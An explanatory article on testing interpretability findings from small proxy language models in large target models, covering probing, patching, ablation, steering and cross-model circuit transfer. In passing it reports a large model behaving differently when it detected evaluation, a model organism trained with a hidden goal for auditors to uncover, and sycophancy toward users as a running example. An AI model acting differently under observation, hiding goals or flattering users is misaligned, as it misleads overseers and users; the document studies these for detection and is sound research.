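# Testing interpretability findings from small models in the large models they are meant to explain

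## Proxy models, target models and the tools for testing claims inside them

Interpretability is the study of how a neural network arrives at its outputs. The networks studied are mostly language models, which take text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assign a probability to every token that might come next. Those probabilities depend on billions of numbers, called parameters, that are set during training. Engineers cannot tell from reading the parameters why a model flatters one user and corrects another. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys mechanistic interpretability, the branch with the strongest claims, in which researchers look for the internal computations behind a behaviour and test them by intervening on them.

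Researchers do much of their interpretability work on small models. A researcher finds a pattern that seems to control some behaviour in a model of two billion parameters, then writes as though the same pattern controlled it in models thirty or a hundred times as large, which is sometimes true. The small model is the *proxy model*, and the large one, which the claim is about, is the *target model*.

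*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) uses "proxy model" more strictly, for a model trained by the same recipe as the target but with far less computing power (for instance, 1 billion parameters instead of 90 billion). The paper is about training experiments, and its main warning is that experiments on proxies alone cannot settle whether a result extends to a larger scale, so researchers also need to run experiments at that scale. If anything, the warning applies with more force in interpretability, where the proxy may simply be whichever open model was available, and can differ from the target in training data, architecture and developer as well as in size.

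### Why researchers start small

Researchers study small models partly because they are cheaper to work with. Barez and colleagues report that training one of the more ambitious interpretability tools on a 9-billion-parameter model can take thousands of GPU-hours, and they regard doing the same on the largest models as intractable for now. By contrast, Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, cite two experiments that transferred steering directions between models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, both for under $80 of GPU time. The low cost also lets a researcher try a dozen sets of prompts on a small model in an afternoon and discard most of them.

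Access matters at least as much. In *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians*, Ji, Yuan and colleagues (2025) sort models by what it takes to run them. Small models fit on a laptop, medium ones need a server cluster, and large proprietary ones are available only through an API, an interface that accepts requests and returns the model's output. The methods below all involve reading or changing the numbers inside a model while it runs, which an ordinary API does not allow. Companies can grant outsiders varying degrees of internal access, but few outsiders have it. Open models have published weights, and some, such as Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, also have ready-made tools.

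Upadhyay and colleagues want the law to require companies to release a small "analog" of each frontier model, arguing that safety interventions transfer reliably from small models to large ones. However, the steering demonstrations they cite stop at 8 billion parameters. They expect, but do not show, that a direction from a 1-billion-parameter model would steer the same concept in a 70-billion-parameter model. König and colleagues also point out that if a behaviour appears only above a certain size, nobody can study it in a smaller model.

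### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. A competent model continues the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris".

At each token position the model keeps a running vector, a long list of numbers, and every layer reads that vector and adds to it. This is the *residual stream*. Leaving out some rescaling, the arithmetic for one layer is

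new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output.

The vector at the "Tower" position starts as the model's embedding for that token. Each layer adds information from the context, until the vector represents the tower in Paris rather than the one in London. Because these contributions are summed, a researcher can remove one or insert another while leaving the other terms unchanged.

*Attention heads* move information between token positions. Each head gives every earlier position a weight and copies over a weighted mixture of the information there, so a head working at "Tower" might put nearly all its weight on the previous token and bring in "Eiffel". Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, tracked such previous-token heads through the training of Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters. The heads developed in strikingly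 similar ways across models, but their location in the network was less consistent. A claim about "head 7 in layer 4" is therefore a poor candidate for transfer to another model, though a claim about what the head does might still hold.

*MLP layers* (multi-layer perceptrons) work on each position separately. They expand the vector, apply a nonlinear function and compress the result. They also seem to handle much of the model's fact retrieval. For example, given a vector that represents the Eiffel Tower, an MLP layer may add a vector that represents Paris. Many recent models replace each MLP with a set of smaller ones, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. A proxy without experts therefore differs from a target with them in architecture as well as size.

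A *direction* is a vector in the space of activations (the numbers a model computes as it runs) that researchers claim stands for a concept or behaviour. Researchers often compute one by taking the average activation over prompts that show the behaviour and subtracting the average over prompts that do not. For example, if activations had only two entries, and prompts the model refuses averaged (3, 1) while prompts it accepts averaged (1, 1), the refusal direction would be (2, 0). A new activation of (4, 5) would then score 4×2 + 5×0 = 8 along it. Real models have directions that strongly affect refusal, but Barez and colleagues caution that finding one does not show that it is the model's only representation of refusal, or a complete one.

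A *circuit* is a set of components and the connections between them that together carry out a computation. In the standard example, two attention heads continue a repeated sequence such as A B C A B. The first head marks each position with the token that came before it. At the second B, the other head finds the position marked "preceded by B" and copies the token there, so the model predicts C.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Researchers use SAEs because individual entries of an activation rarely have a single meaning. An SAE is trained to reconstruct activations accurately, with a penalty for using many features at once. For an activation with 2,000 entries and a dictionary of 16,000 features, perhaps 32 features would be active on a given token, and one of them might respond to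 French landmarks. A *transcoder* is a similar network that learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input.

### Four ways to test a claim

An invented example shows how the tests differ. A researcher studies an open model with 2 billion parameters and 26 layers. She gives it factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and it agrees with the user 40% of the time. She takes the average activation at layer 13 when the model agrees, subtracts the average when it corrects the user, and believes the resulting direction controls agreement. She wants to claim that a 70-billion-parameter model, which thousands of people use, agrees with its users for the same reason.

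*Probing* tests whether an activation contains the information. A probe is a simple classifier, usually a weighted sum of the activation's entries plus a constant, trained to predict from the activation whether the model is about to agree. If it predicts well on new questions, the information is present in a form that is easy to read out, but later layers may not use it. The probe may also be detecting something that merely accompanies agreement, such as how sure the user sounds. Barez and colleagues therefore regard probes as most productive for generating hypotheses, though they allow that a detector can be useful without a causal explanation.

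*Patching* tests whether the output depends on a particular activation. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the method as three runs. The researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", and finally runs it on the Colosseum prompt again with one component's activation replaced by the stored one. If the model answers "Paris" in the third run but not the second, that component matters for the answer. In the agreement example, the two prompts would be the same question with and without the user's wrong guess, and the researcher would swap only the part of the activation that lies along the direction she is testing.

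*Ablation* tests what the model loses when something is gone. The researcher sets a component to zero or to its average value or, for a direction v, subtracts from each activation h the part that lies along it:

h′ = h − (h·v / ‖v‖²) v.

Suppose the 2-billion-parameter model now agrees with wrong users 15% of the time instead of 40%, and writes as well as before. That is good evidence that the direction was partly causing the agreement. If nothing had changed, she could not have ruled the direction out, because transformers often carry the same information along several routes, and another route might have preserved the behaviour.

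*Steering* tests whether changing the activation changes the behaviour in the predicted way. She adds a multiple of the direction to the activation while the model runs, h′ = h + αv, where α sets the strength, and agreement rises to 75%. Researchers have used steering on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a large commercial model that behaved differently when there were signs that it was being evaluated. They suppressed this awareness with a steering vector to see how the model acted without it. Successful steering shows that adding the vector influences the behaviour, but it does not explain the mechanism, since the vector may disturb several features together or reach the behaviour by a path that the model does not ordinarily use.

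### Other things that go by the name of proxy

Authors in this field also use "proxy" for three things that are not small stand-ins for large models, and each raises its own doubt.

Barez and colleagues apply "proxy model" to SAEs and transcoders when these stand in for the target's own computation. One method replaces a model's MLP layers with transcoders and traces circuits in the substitute, whose parts are easier to label. Researchers train the substitute on the target's own activations, so it doesn't help anyone without access to the target. The substitute also may not be faithful to the target, because two networks can produce the same output through different internal computations. Failing to find a circuit for deception in the substitute therefore doesn't show that the target lacks one.

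A *proxy task* is one that researchers can score today and treat as a sign of progress towards something they cannot yet measure. For example, one group trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and had teams of auditors try to discover it, as practice for when such a goal arises unplanned. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that success on such tasks is informative only if it identifies structure that matters beyond the task and rules out rival explanations that would solve the task just as well but fail on the real objective. This seems right, and it also applies to the agreement example, where a direction for "begin the answer with yes" could pass many of the same tests.

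The model with the implanted goal was a *model organism*, a model deliberately trained to show an unwanted behaviour so that people can study it. A model organism can be any size, but its behaviour is introduced artificially, usually through fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). König and colleagues distinguish between replacing the model in an experiment and replacing the treatment. A 2-billion-parameter model organism involves both. Its small size leaves open whether the result generalises, and the use of fine-tuning in place of the original training leaves open whether the experiment has measured the right phenomenon at all.

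### From finding to decision

After finding something in the proxy, the researcher has to state it as a claim about the target. The claim should specify the model and version, the behaviour, the size of the effect and how strongly it asserts causation, since probe and steering results don't support the same causal claims. Then she should estimate how likely the claim is to hold, based on the resemblance between the two models and the record of similar findings. Ideally, she does this before anyone has looked inside the target, so that hindsight doesn't bias the estimate.

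If activations in her small model have 2,304 entries and those in the large one have 8,192, she cannot add a direction from the small model to the large model's activations. She can *move* the direction with an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) fitted to the activations of both models on the same texts. Or she can *re-derive* it by repeating her original procedure in the 70-billion-parameter model. A moved direction that works suggests that the two models represent agreement in related ways. Success with a re-derived direction is weaker evidence of that, since it shows only that her method finds something useful in both models, but it may be all that a practitioner needs.

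Researchers then *test* the claim in the target, using some or all of the four methods. If the target is closed, only the company's staff and people to whom it has given access can do this. The results still need *interpreting*, especially the failures. If steering doesn't change the model's agreement, the large model may have no such direction, or the map may have been poor, the layer wrong or α too small. Finally, somebody has to *decide* how to use the finding. Using it to choose the next experiment risks a few days of work. Relying on it to catch a deployed model that tells people what they want to hear is much riskier, so it calls for more evidence from the target itself.

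## Writing a small-model finding as a claim the target can refute

The researcher with the agreement direction wants to claim that the 70-billion-parameter model agrees with its users "for the same reason" as her 2-billion-parameter one. Nothing she could find in the large model would clearly contradict that. If she found a similar direction there at a very different depth, she could decide after seeing the result whether to count it as the same mechanism.

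### What would have to match

Trott proposes five axes along which parts of two models might correspond. His example claims are about attention heads. The right-hand column below applies the same axes to the agreement direction.

| Axis | Claim about attention heads | Claim about the agreement direction |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Heads that do X exist in both models | Removing the direction lowers agreement with wrong users in both |
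| Position | Heads that do X sit halfway through the layers in both | The direction has most effect at about half depth in both |
| Development | Heads that do X appear after about 2 billion training tokens in both | The direction begins to affect answers at the same stage of training |
| Relation | Heads that do X sit one layer after heads that do Y | In both models, heads that read the user's guess write to the direction |
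| Configuration | Heads that do X occupy the same region of weight space | The direction makes similar angles with other known directions, such as refusal |

Trott treats a match in function as the minimum requirement, and as probably the only strictly necessary one. Matches on the other axes make it less likely that two components do the same job by coincidence. Induction heads, the copying heads in the A B C A B circuit, do well by this standard. They appear in models of various sizes, at similar points in training and similar relative depths, and they work with a previous-token head.

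Even "the same function" needs a precise definition. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that a circuit found on one variant of a task often fails to explain the same model's behaviour on another variant. This did not happen with every task; in arithmetic, no pair of variants failed in both directions.

A claim about "agreement" in general could be true of one kind of agreement and false of another. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) separates factual sycophancy, where a model corrects a false claim and then accepts it under pressure, from opinion sycophancy, where it drops a neutral stance to endorse the user's view. A probe trained on the factual kind reached an AUC of 0.91 on the opinion kind in Gemma-3-12B but only 0.61 in Llama-3.1-8B. AUC is the probability that the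 probe ranks a random sycophantic example above a random non-sycophantic one, so guessing gives 0.5. The steering vectors for the two kinds pointed in similar directions in Gemma (cosine 0.84) but were nearly perpendicular in Llama (−0.11). The researcher tested factual questions, so her claim should cover only those.

### Previous-token heads in four sizes of Pythia

Trott used previous-token heads to test two of his axes, development and position. Pythia is useful for this because its developers released nine versions of each of several sizes, trained from different random starting weights (seeds), with checkpoints saved along the way. He ran the models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters on ten English stories at 16 checkpoints, and gave each head the score

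R = (1/(n − 1)) Σ A(i, i − 1), summed from i = 2 to n,

where A(i, i − 1) is the attention that token i gives to the token before it in a sentence of n tokens. A head that always looked one token back would score 1.

In all four sizes, the best head's score tended to start climbing near training step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. Larger models started slightly earlier, climbed more steeply and peaked higher. The curves of two seeds of the same size had an average correlation of 0.99, and those of different sizes 0.95. The shared onset is better evidence than these correlations, because any two curves that start low and rise once to a plateau will correlate strongly. However, most of the checkpoints fall at or before step 1,000, so later changes can be timed only coarsely.

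The heads' position was less consistent than their development. In the smallest model they formed in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others, and across sizes there was only some sign of a peak in the middle layers. This is a problem for anyone testing a commercial model, because development, the better-supported axis, requires checkpoints that few developers release. Position is easy to check with internal access, but it agrees less well even between near-identical models.

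Trott measured where attention heads attend but did not test whether the models' predictions depend on those heads, so the study provides little evidence about what the heads do. He also chose a very simple component that he expected to find in small models, and the target in the running example is about 170 times larger than the largest model he used. Agreeing with users probably depends a good deal on later fine-tuning, which the Pythia models never had.

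Small models take little compute to train, so experiments on them can be repeated many times. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained models of two, four and eight layers 50 times per configuration and looked for each head's closest match in the other runs. In one eight-layer model, the average similarity fell from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5. Deeper models diverged more in their middle layers, while the residual stream was comparatively stable. These results favour claims about residual-stream directions over claims about particular heads. Repeated runs can also show that a finding is an accident of one seed, and a single small model that is an exception refutes the claim that all transformers work a certain way. However, no number of small models can establish that a 70-billion-parameter model works that way.

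### What each kind of evidence supports

Once the researcher has settled what should match, she still has to decide how strong a causal claim to make. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi and colleagues sort such claims using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three-rung ladder, with refusal as their example.

*Association* means that an activation h predicts refusal y, that is, p(y | h) differs from p(y). A successful probe supports only the claim that refusal can be decoded from that layer.

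*Intervention* tests whether refusal changes when the researcher sets the activation to a chosen value, written in Pearl's notation as p(y | do(h := h̃)). Patching, ablation and steering all provide this kind of evidence. They support the claim that changing this activation changes refusal on the prompts tested, but leave open whether other routes would also change refusal and whether the effect holds for new attacks.

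*Counterfactual* claims concern a single occasion, such as whether a model jailbroken by a particular prompt would have refused had one activation been different. A researcher can rerun the same prompt with that activation changed, whereas nobody in medicine can rerun the same patient on the same day without the drug. The rerun shows what the model would have produced under that exact edit, but not what would have happened "if the model had not been deferring to the user", because that depends on what else would have been different. Joshi and colleagues list it as an open question when patching and a true counterfactual coincide.

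A common mistake is to conclude that a model uses information because a probe can read it. Joshi and colleagues give the example of BERT, an older language model. Linear probes can read parts of speech from its activations with over 97% accuracy, but removing the information those probes relied on hardly harmed BERT's language modelling. One way to avoid this mistake is to follow the probe with an intervention. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) does this by using the weights of its sycophancy probes as steering directions.

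Joshi and colleagues also examined 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that 53.5% could be read as stronger than the method supported. Discounting conventional phrases such as "the circuit" lowers the figure to 47%. Claude Opus 4.5 did the main annotation, and ratings from seven language models that repeated the exercise showed only moderate agreement about how strong the wording was. The study measured wording, so it does not suggest that half the findings are wrong. The vocabulary is also unsettled. The study's codebook treats "encodes" as a mark of the strongest kind of claim, but its checklist for practitioners lists the word under association. The researcher would do better to avoid the word and write down what she will change and what she will measure.

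### What the direction does

A successful intervention is still consistent with several explanations. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes causal relevance (changing the component changes the behaviour) from causal role (what the component contributes to the computation). In one of its examples, briefly silencing a region of the zebra finch's brain disrupts the bird's song at once, but when researchers destroy the region permanently, the song recovers. The sudden silencing had disturbed downstream circuits, so its effect on the song was a poor guide to what the region itself does. Language models raise a similar difficulty because later components can partly compensate for an ablated attention head, by amounts that vary across inputs.

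Hu and colleagues recommend stating the operation that a component is supposed to perform, then working out what else should happen if it does. The agreement direction might represent deference to the user, doubt about the model's own answer, or a tendency to open with "yes", and any of these would explain why agreement drops when the researcher removes it. She can tell them apart by adding the direction when the user has offered no guess. If it represents deference, the answers should stay much the same, because there is no guess to defer to. If it represents doubt, the model should hedge or abandon correct answers. If it represents a tendency to open with "yes", the model should say yes more often to plain yes-or-no questions.

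### Choosing the proxy

A proxy must show the behaviour, but that isn't sufficient. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) pushed back on correct answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, which switched to a wrong answer 41.8% and 43.1% of the time. On held-out questions, the best AUC for a direction separating cases where the model gave in from those where it held firm was 0.58 in Qwen and 0.55 in Llama, well short of the 0.70 they had fixed in advance. The same procedure detected whether the user had pushed back at all with an AUC of 1.00, so it could find a direction when one existed. A smaller pilot with Qwen had given an AUC of 0.81 for giving in versus holding firm, but it had only 52 episodes from 13 questions, and they scored the direction on the same data they had used to find it.

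They looked at only one token position, just before the answer, and a usable direction may exist elsewhere. Still, someone who had chosen either model as a proxy would have found no direction to test in a larger model or, without the held-out questions, a spurious one. Somewhat larger proxies may be worth the money. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) reports that activations explained 74% of the variation in sycophancy strength in an 8-billion-parameter model and 48% in a 1.5-billion-parameter one, but the models come from different families, so size may not explain the difference.

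A chain of intermediate models is better than a single jump, mainly because it makes a failure easier to locate. In the running example, the proxy and target differ in both size and family, so the researcher could insert a 9-billion-parameter sibling of the proxy and an 8-billion-parameter sibling of the target. The first step, from 2 to 9 billion parameters, changes mostly size; the second, from 9 to 8 billion, changes mostly family; and the third changes mostly size again. If the direction disappears at the second step, a larger proxy from the original family won't help. Intermediate sizes can also reveal a pattern that a comparison of only the smallest and largest models would miss. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in one family, recalling capital cities took three attention heads at 0.5 billion parameters, two at 1.5 billion and three again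 at 3 billion.

### The test plan

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) says a falsifiable claim needs a stable causal unit, predictable effects of intervening on it, and clear criteria for success or failure. Researchers need to make these criteria numerical and set them before the analysis. As *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) points out, this prevents anyone from quietly weakening a claim after it fails to meet them.

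The plan also has to name the procedure that produces the direction. One example would confirm the claim that "some direction in the target controls agreement", but no failed search could refute it. He and colleagues found a similar asymmetry with circuits. One working set of heads shows that a small set suffices, but ruling out every pair of heads in a model took them between 100,000 and 300,000 interventions.

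For the size of the effect, raw agreement rates won't do, because the target may agree with wrong users much less often than the proxy. The researcher can instead use the share of suggested errors that ablation removes:

share removed = (a₀ − a₁) / (a₀ − b).

Here a₀ is the agreement rate before ablation, a₁ is the rate afterwards, and b is how often the model gives the same wrong answer when nobody has suggested it. In the proxy, a₀ was 40% and a₁ was 15%. If b is 5%, ablation removed 25/35, or 71%, of the agreement above b. If the two intermediate models give 62% and 55%, she predicts about 50% for the target and sets the threshold at 30%.

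Layer 13 is halfway through the 26-layer proxy, which corresponds to layer 40 in an 80-layer target. Trott's results on position are a reason not to predict a single layer, so the researcher allows any layer in the middle third of the depth, where Baez and colleagues also looked for their best steering layer. Trying 27 layers gives her 27 chances of a lucky result, so she chooses the layer on half of the questions and tests it on the other half.

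| Item | What the researcher writes down |
|---|---|
| Target | The 70-billion-parameter model, one named release |
| Claim | Removing one direction from the residual stream lowers agreement with users who suggest a wrong answer to a factual question |
| Direction | Average activation when the model agrees minus average when it corrects the user, computed in the target on 1,000 questions |
| Layers | One layer between 27 and 53 of 80, chosen on those same questions |
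| Prediction | On 1,000 new questions, ablation removes about 50% of suggested errors, and steering raises agreement |
| Role | Deference: steering leaves answers much the same when the user offers no guess |
| Controls | Twenty random directions; a direction for "the user offered a guess", which the procedure should find easily; accuracy on ordinary questions; agreement with users who are right |
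| Counts against the claim | The 95% interval for the share removed lies wholly below 30%, steering does not raise agreement, or random directions do as well |
| No verdict | The interval includes 30%, a₀ − b is under 5 percentage points, the easy control fails, or the grader cannot classify over 10% of answers |
| Scope | English, factual questions, this release |

The number of questions can determine whether the test is conclusive. Suppose agreement in the target falls from 20% to 12%, with b at 4%, so that ablation removes half the suggested errors. On 1,000 questions, if 100 answers stop agreeing and 20 start, the 95% interval for that fraction runs from about 37% to 63% (treating the denominator as known), and the claim passes. On 200 questions with the same proportions, the interval runs from 21% to 79%, which is too wide to show whether the claim passes or fails.

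The "no verdict" row keeps an uninformative test from being counted as a refutation. If the target almost never agrees with wrong users, ablation has almost nothing to remove. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) recommends a similar rule for abandoning a model that gives too many invalid outputs. It also recommends defining the eligible models so precisely that an outsider could tell whether a new release qualifies, which is useful if the company replaces the target halfway through the project.

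The plan should also specify how answers will be graded. Aamir and Bin Adil found that searching answers for the correct string understated capitulation by 18 to 24 percentage points, because an answer like "it's not Mars, it's Venus" still contains "Mars". Of their two models, Qwen capitulated most often to "Are you sure?" and Llama to an emotional appeal. The researcher should therefore choose several wordings of the user's guess in advance and use all of them in every model.

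He and colleagues registered 223 claims of this kind about circuits in seven models of up to 7.6 billion parameters, and predicted how many interventions each would need. They confirmed 220, and 89% of those needed a number within the predicted range, which shows that such planning is practical. But they had already searched each model for candidate heads and run a pilot in it, so the success rate is weak evidence about predictions carried over from a different model. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) has a stricter rule, under which a prediction counts as frozen only if it is based on features of single models and predates any cross-model score for the new models. The paper also lists every prediction that failed.

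The researcher can follow the same rule by depositing a dated copy of the plan before anyone runs the 70-billion-parameter model on her questions. If ablation then works but steering also changes answers when the user has offered no guess, the results refute her account of the direction as deference but not her claim about agreement.

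## How often findings from small models have held in larger ones

Before the researcher deposits her plan, she should add an estimate of how likely the claim is to pass. Published comparisons of small and large models can inform the estimate, but researchers use "holds" for different results. It can mean that the larger model carries out the same steps with different attention heads, or that a direction taken from one model changes the behaviour of another. A claim can easily hold in one sense and fail in the other.

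### Algorithms that outlast their components

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, looked for circuits in Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at checkpoints covering 300 billion tokens of training. They used four simple tasks. In one, the model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". The others tested pronoun gender, subject-verb agreement and whether the model could pick a year later than one in the prompt. For each model and checkpoint, they searched for the smallest circuit that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance when everything outside it ran on a corrupted prompt.

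In the 160-million-parameter model, some heads detect that John appears twice, others use this to direct attention away from John, and a last group copies the remaining name. Tigges and colleagues measured how much each step mattered in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. Ablating the heads responsible for a step generally did more than half as much damage as ablating everything that could affect the same point in the circuit, and more than 70% as much for the heads that produce the answer. The algorithm therefore held across a roughly 18-fold increase in model size.

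Individual heads were much less stable. One head in the 160-million-parameter model began copying names after 4 billion tokens of training and abruptly stopped at 30 billion, but the model kept doing the task. Larger models also tended to have circuits with more components, and the correlation between model size and number of components ranged from 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task. All the models came from one family and the tasks were ones that small models can do, which favoured agreement between sizes. Tigges and colleagues think it very possible that harder tasks, which can be solved by more algorithms, would show a different pattern.

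A more recent study of grammar adds a second model family and models of up to 12 billion parameters. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, studied sentences such as "The man knows who the teacher liked", where "who" is the object of "liked", so no object should follow the verb. If "that" replaces "who", the verb needs an object after it, such as "her". They patched activations between pairs like this in seven constructions, including questions and relative clauses. In Pythia 1B, the same few heads carried the information to the verb in all seven. They also found a mechanism shared across the constructions in Pythia 2.8B and 6.9B and in Gemma 3 1B and 12B, although it operated in earlier layers in models with more layers.

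Kumon and Yanaka ran the same analysis on words like "any", which need a suitable context such as a negation or a question. They found no single mechanism across eight constructions. Studying only the "who" sentences could have led to the claim that language models handle grammatical dependencies in a unified way, which would have been wrong even within the small model.

An effect can vary in strength across models even when it peaks at a similar relative depth. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) reports patching activations from one pattern-completion task into another in four models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. The best layer was always 29% to 31% of the way through the model, but the success rate ranged from 0.40 in the Gemma model to 0.90 in the larger Llama and the Qwen. Some variation is unrelated to model size. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) reports signs that copies of Pythia-14M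 trained from different seeds use different mechanisms for the same task.

### Small models that solve the problem another way

*A Implies B* (2024) describes a case in which results from small models led researchers to the wrong expectation about large ones. The problem gives rules and facts, for example "A or B implies C. D implies E. A is true. B is false. D is true", and asks for the truth value of C. Three-layer transformers solved it almost perfectly but mixed the steps together, and their residual stream already contained a readable partial answer at the second layer. The researchers therefore did not expect to find separate components for each step in large models.

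Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B use four groups of attention heads to answer questions from given rules and facts. The models do little with the rules and facts until they reach the question. Then one group finds the relevant rule, another moves it to where the answer will begin, a third looks up the facts and a fourth chooses the answer. In Gemma-2-9B, a circuit of 13 heads preserved 94% of the model's preference for the correct answer over the alternative. Removing any one of the four groups left at most 17% of that preference.

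Size may not be the main reason for this difference, because the three-layer models were trained only on the logic problem, whereas the large ones were trained on general text and saw a few worked examples in the prompt. The result is better evidence against extrapolating from toy models than from a general-purpose model with 2 billion parameters. The same four groups appeared in both Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B. The larger model worked more in parallel and had extra heads that responded to "and" and "or", but the researchers had also given it "and" problems, which they did not give the smaller one.

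Circuits can also change with size within a single family of ordinary language models. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) tested factual recall in three Qwen2.5 models, using prompts such as "The capital of France is". The most important head was in layer 4 in the 0.5-billion-parameter model but in layer 0, the first layer, in the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models. Ablating all attention heads in layer 0 reduced accuracy by 36% in the smallest model, 97% in the middle one and 93% in the largest.

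Three model sizes are too few to show how abrupt this change is, though Venkatesh calls it a phase transition. Layer 0 also may not be where the larger models recall facts. Every later layer depends on its output, so damaging it could disrupt many abilities at once. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the top head for recall was also the top head for the names task, which suggests that both tasks may rely on something more general that it does. For the smallest model, the paper's text gives eight as the number of ablations needed to break recall, but its table gives one.

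### Attention type or model family?

Venkatesh claims more broadly that attention type predicts a circuit's concentration better than parameter count does. An attention head weights earlier positions by comparing its *query* with their *keys*, and it copies their *values*. In Pythia, every head has its own keys and values. Qwen2.5 uses *grouped-query attention*, in which several heads share them. For example, the 12 heads in each layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B share two sets.

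| Task | Ablations to do 80% damage in Pythia-1.4B | In Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Factual recall (facts that all models in the family know) | 50 | 1 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 22 | 6 |
| Names task | 2 | 1 |

Part of the gap comes from the counting method. Venkatesh explains that ablating one set of keys and values disrupts every head that uses it, which is six heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B but one in Pythia. Adjusting for this removes the difference on the names task but leaves a large one on factual recall.

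Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, give a reason to doubt that grouped-query attention explains where models recall facts. They studied 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. In each, they added noise to the subject of a factual prompt, then restored one component at a time to see which brought back the right answer. Early MLP layers mattered most in GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B, whereas early attention layers had an unusually large effect in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Since Llama and Qwen both use grouped-query attention, attention type alone cannot explain the difference. Neither can MLP size, the number of heads or the vocabulary.

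Venkatesh's main claim is about how few heads a circuit needs, so a difference in location does not refute it. But Choe and colleagues also found that the effect was concentrated in a few attention layers in Qwen and spread fairly evenly across them in Llama. The Llama result would be unexpected if sharing keys and values were enough to concentrate recall. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that the most influential single head could flip 43% to 63% of decisions in models with ordinary attention, but only 20% in models with grouped-query attention, which suggests that sharing keys and values may even make influence less concentrated.

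Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe, which Venkatesh acknowledges could confound the comparison. Isolating the effect of attention would require training two models that differ only in attention. Until then, family is probably safer to match than attention alone when choosing a proxy, because it covers all of these differences at once. Choe and colleagues found some support for this in the smaller models that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models. These mostly kept the recall pattern of the model they started from.

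The two studies also had different results for the same model. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, Choe and colleagues found the attention effect concentrated in the fourth layer, while Venkatesh's ablations pointed to the first. Even within Choe and colleagues' study, the result depended on the intervention. Corrupting the most important attention layer removed only 8% of the effect in that model, but blocking several early attention layers made a large difference. A researcher who uses one method in the proxy and another in the target may therefore mistake a difference between methods for a difference between models.

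### How much transfers, in numbers

Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, measured how well a small model's circuit predicts a larger one's. They scored the importance of every attention head and MLP layer in the small model and learned a matrix that converts these scores into scores for the large model. They checked how well the large model's components with the highest converted scores reproduced its behaviour on their own, and compared the result with that of a circuit found directly in the large model.

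On multiple-choice questions, they reported each result as a share of the direct circuit's score. Because an untrained, random matrix scores about 0.25, the last column below gives that share after subtracting the random score from both the result and the direct circuit's score.

| Small to large model | Transferred circuit | Direct circuit | Reported recovery | Recovery above random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
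| Llama-3, 1B to 3B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 103% | 105% |
| Llama-3, 1B to 8B | 0.51 | 1.02 | 50% | 34% |
| Llama-3, 3B to 8B | 0.46 | 1.02 | 45% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 1.5B | 0.30 | 1.07 | 28% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 3B | 0.37 | 1.13 | 33% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B to 3B | 0.33 | 1.13 | 29% | 6% |

There was little to match in the first row, despite its apparently complete success, because the direct circuit in the 3-billion-parameter Llama was itself poor. In Qwen2.5, very little transferred even when the larger model had only twice as many parameters. Shao and colleagues also tried simply matching components by relative depth, from Llama-3 1B to 3B, and did no better than random on any of six tasks. They note that most direct circuit work stops at about 8 billion parameters, though one study examined the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla.

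Directions have transferred much better. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, moved directions between all 110 ordered pairs of 11 models, which came from five families and had 1 to 72 billion parameters. When they fitted the map between models on ordinary questions, a transferred refusal direction had on average 54% of the effect of the target model's own. Adding 32 prompts of the relevant kind raised this to 102%. Random directions had at most 1% of the effect. The size gap between models made little difference, and a direction from a 1-billion-parameter Llama steered the 70-billion-parameter one with 101% of the effect of the larger model's own direction.

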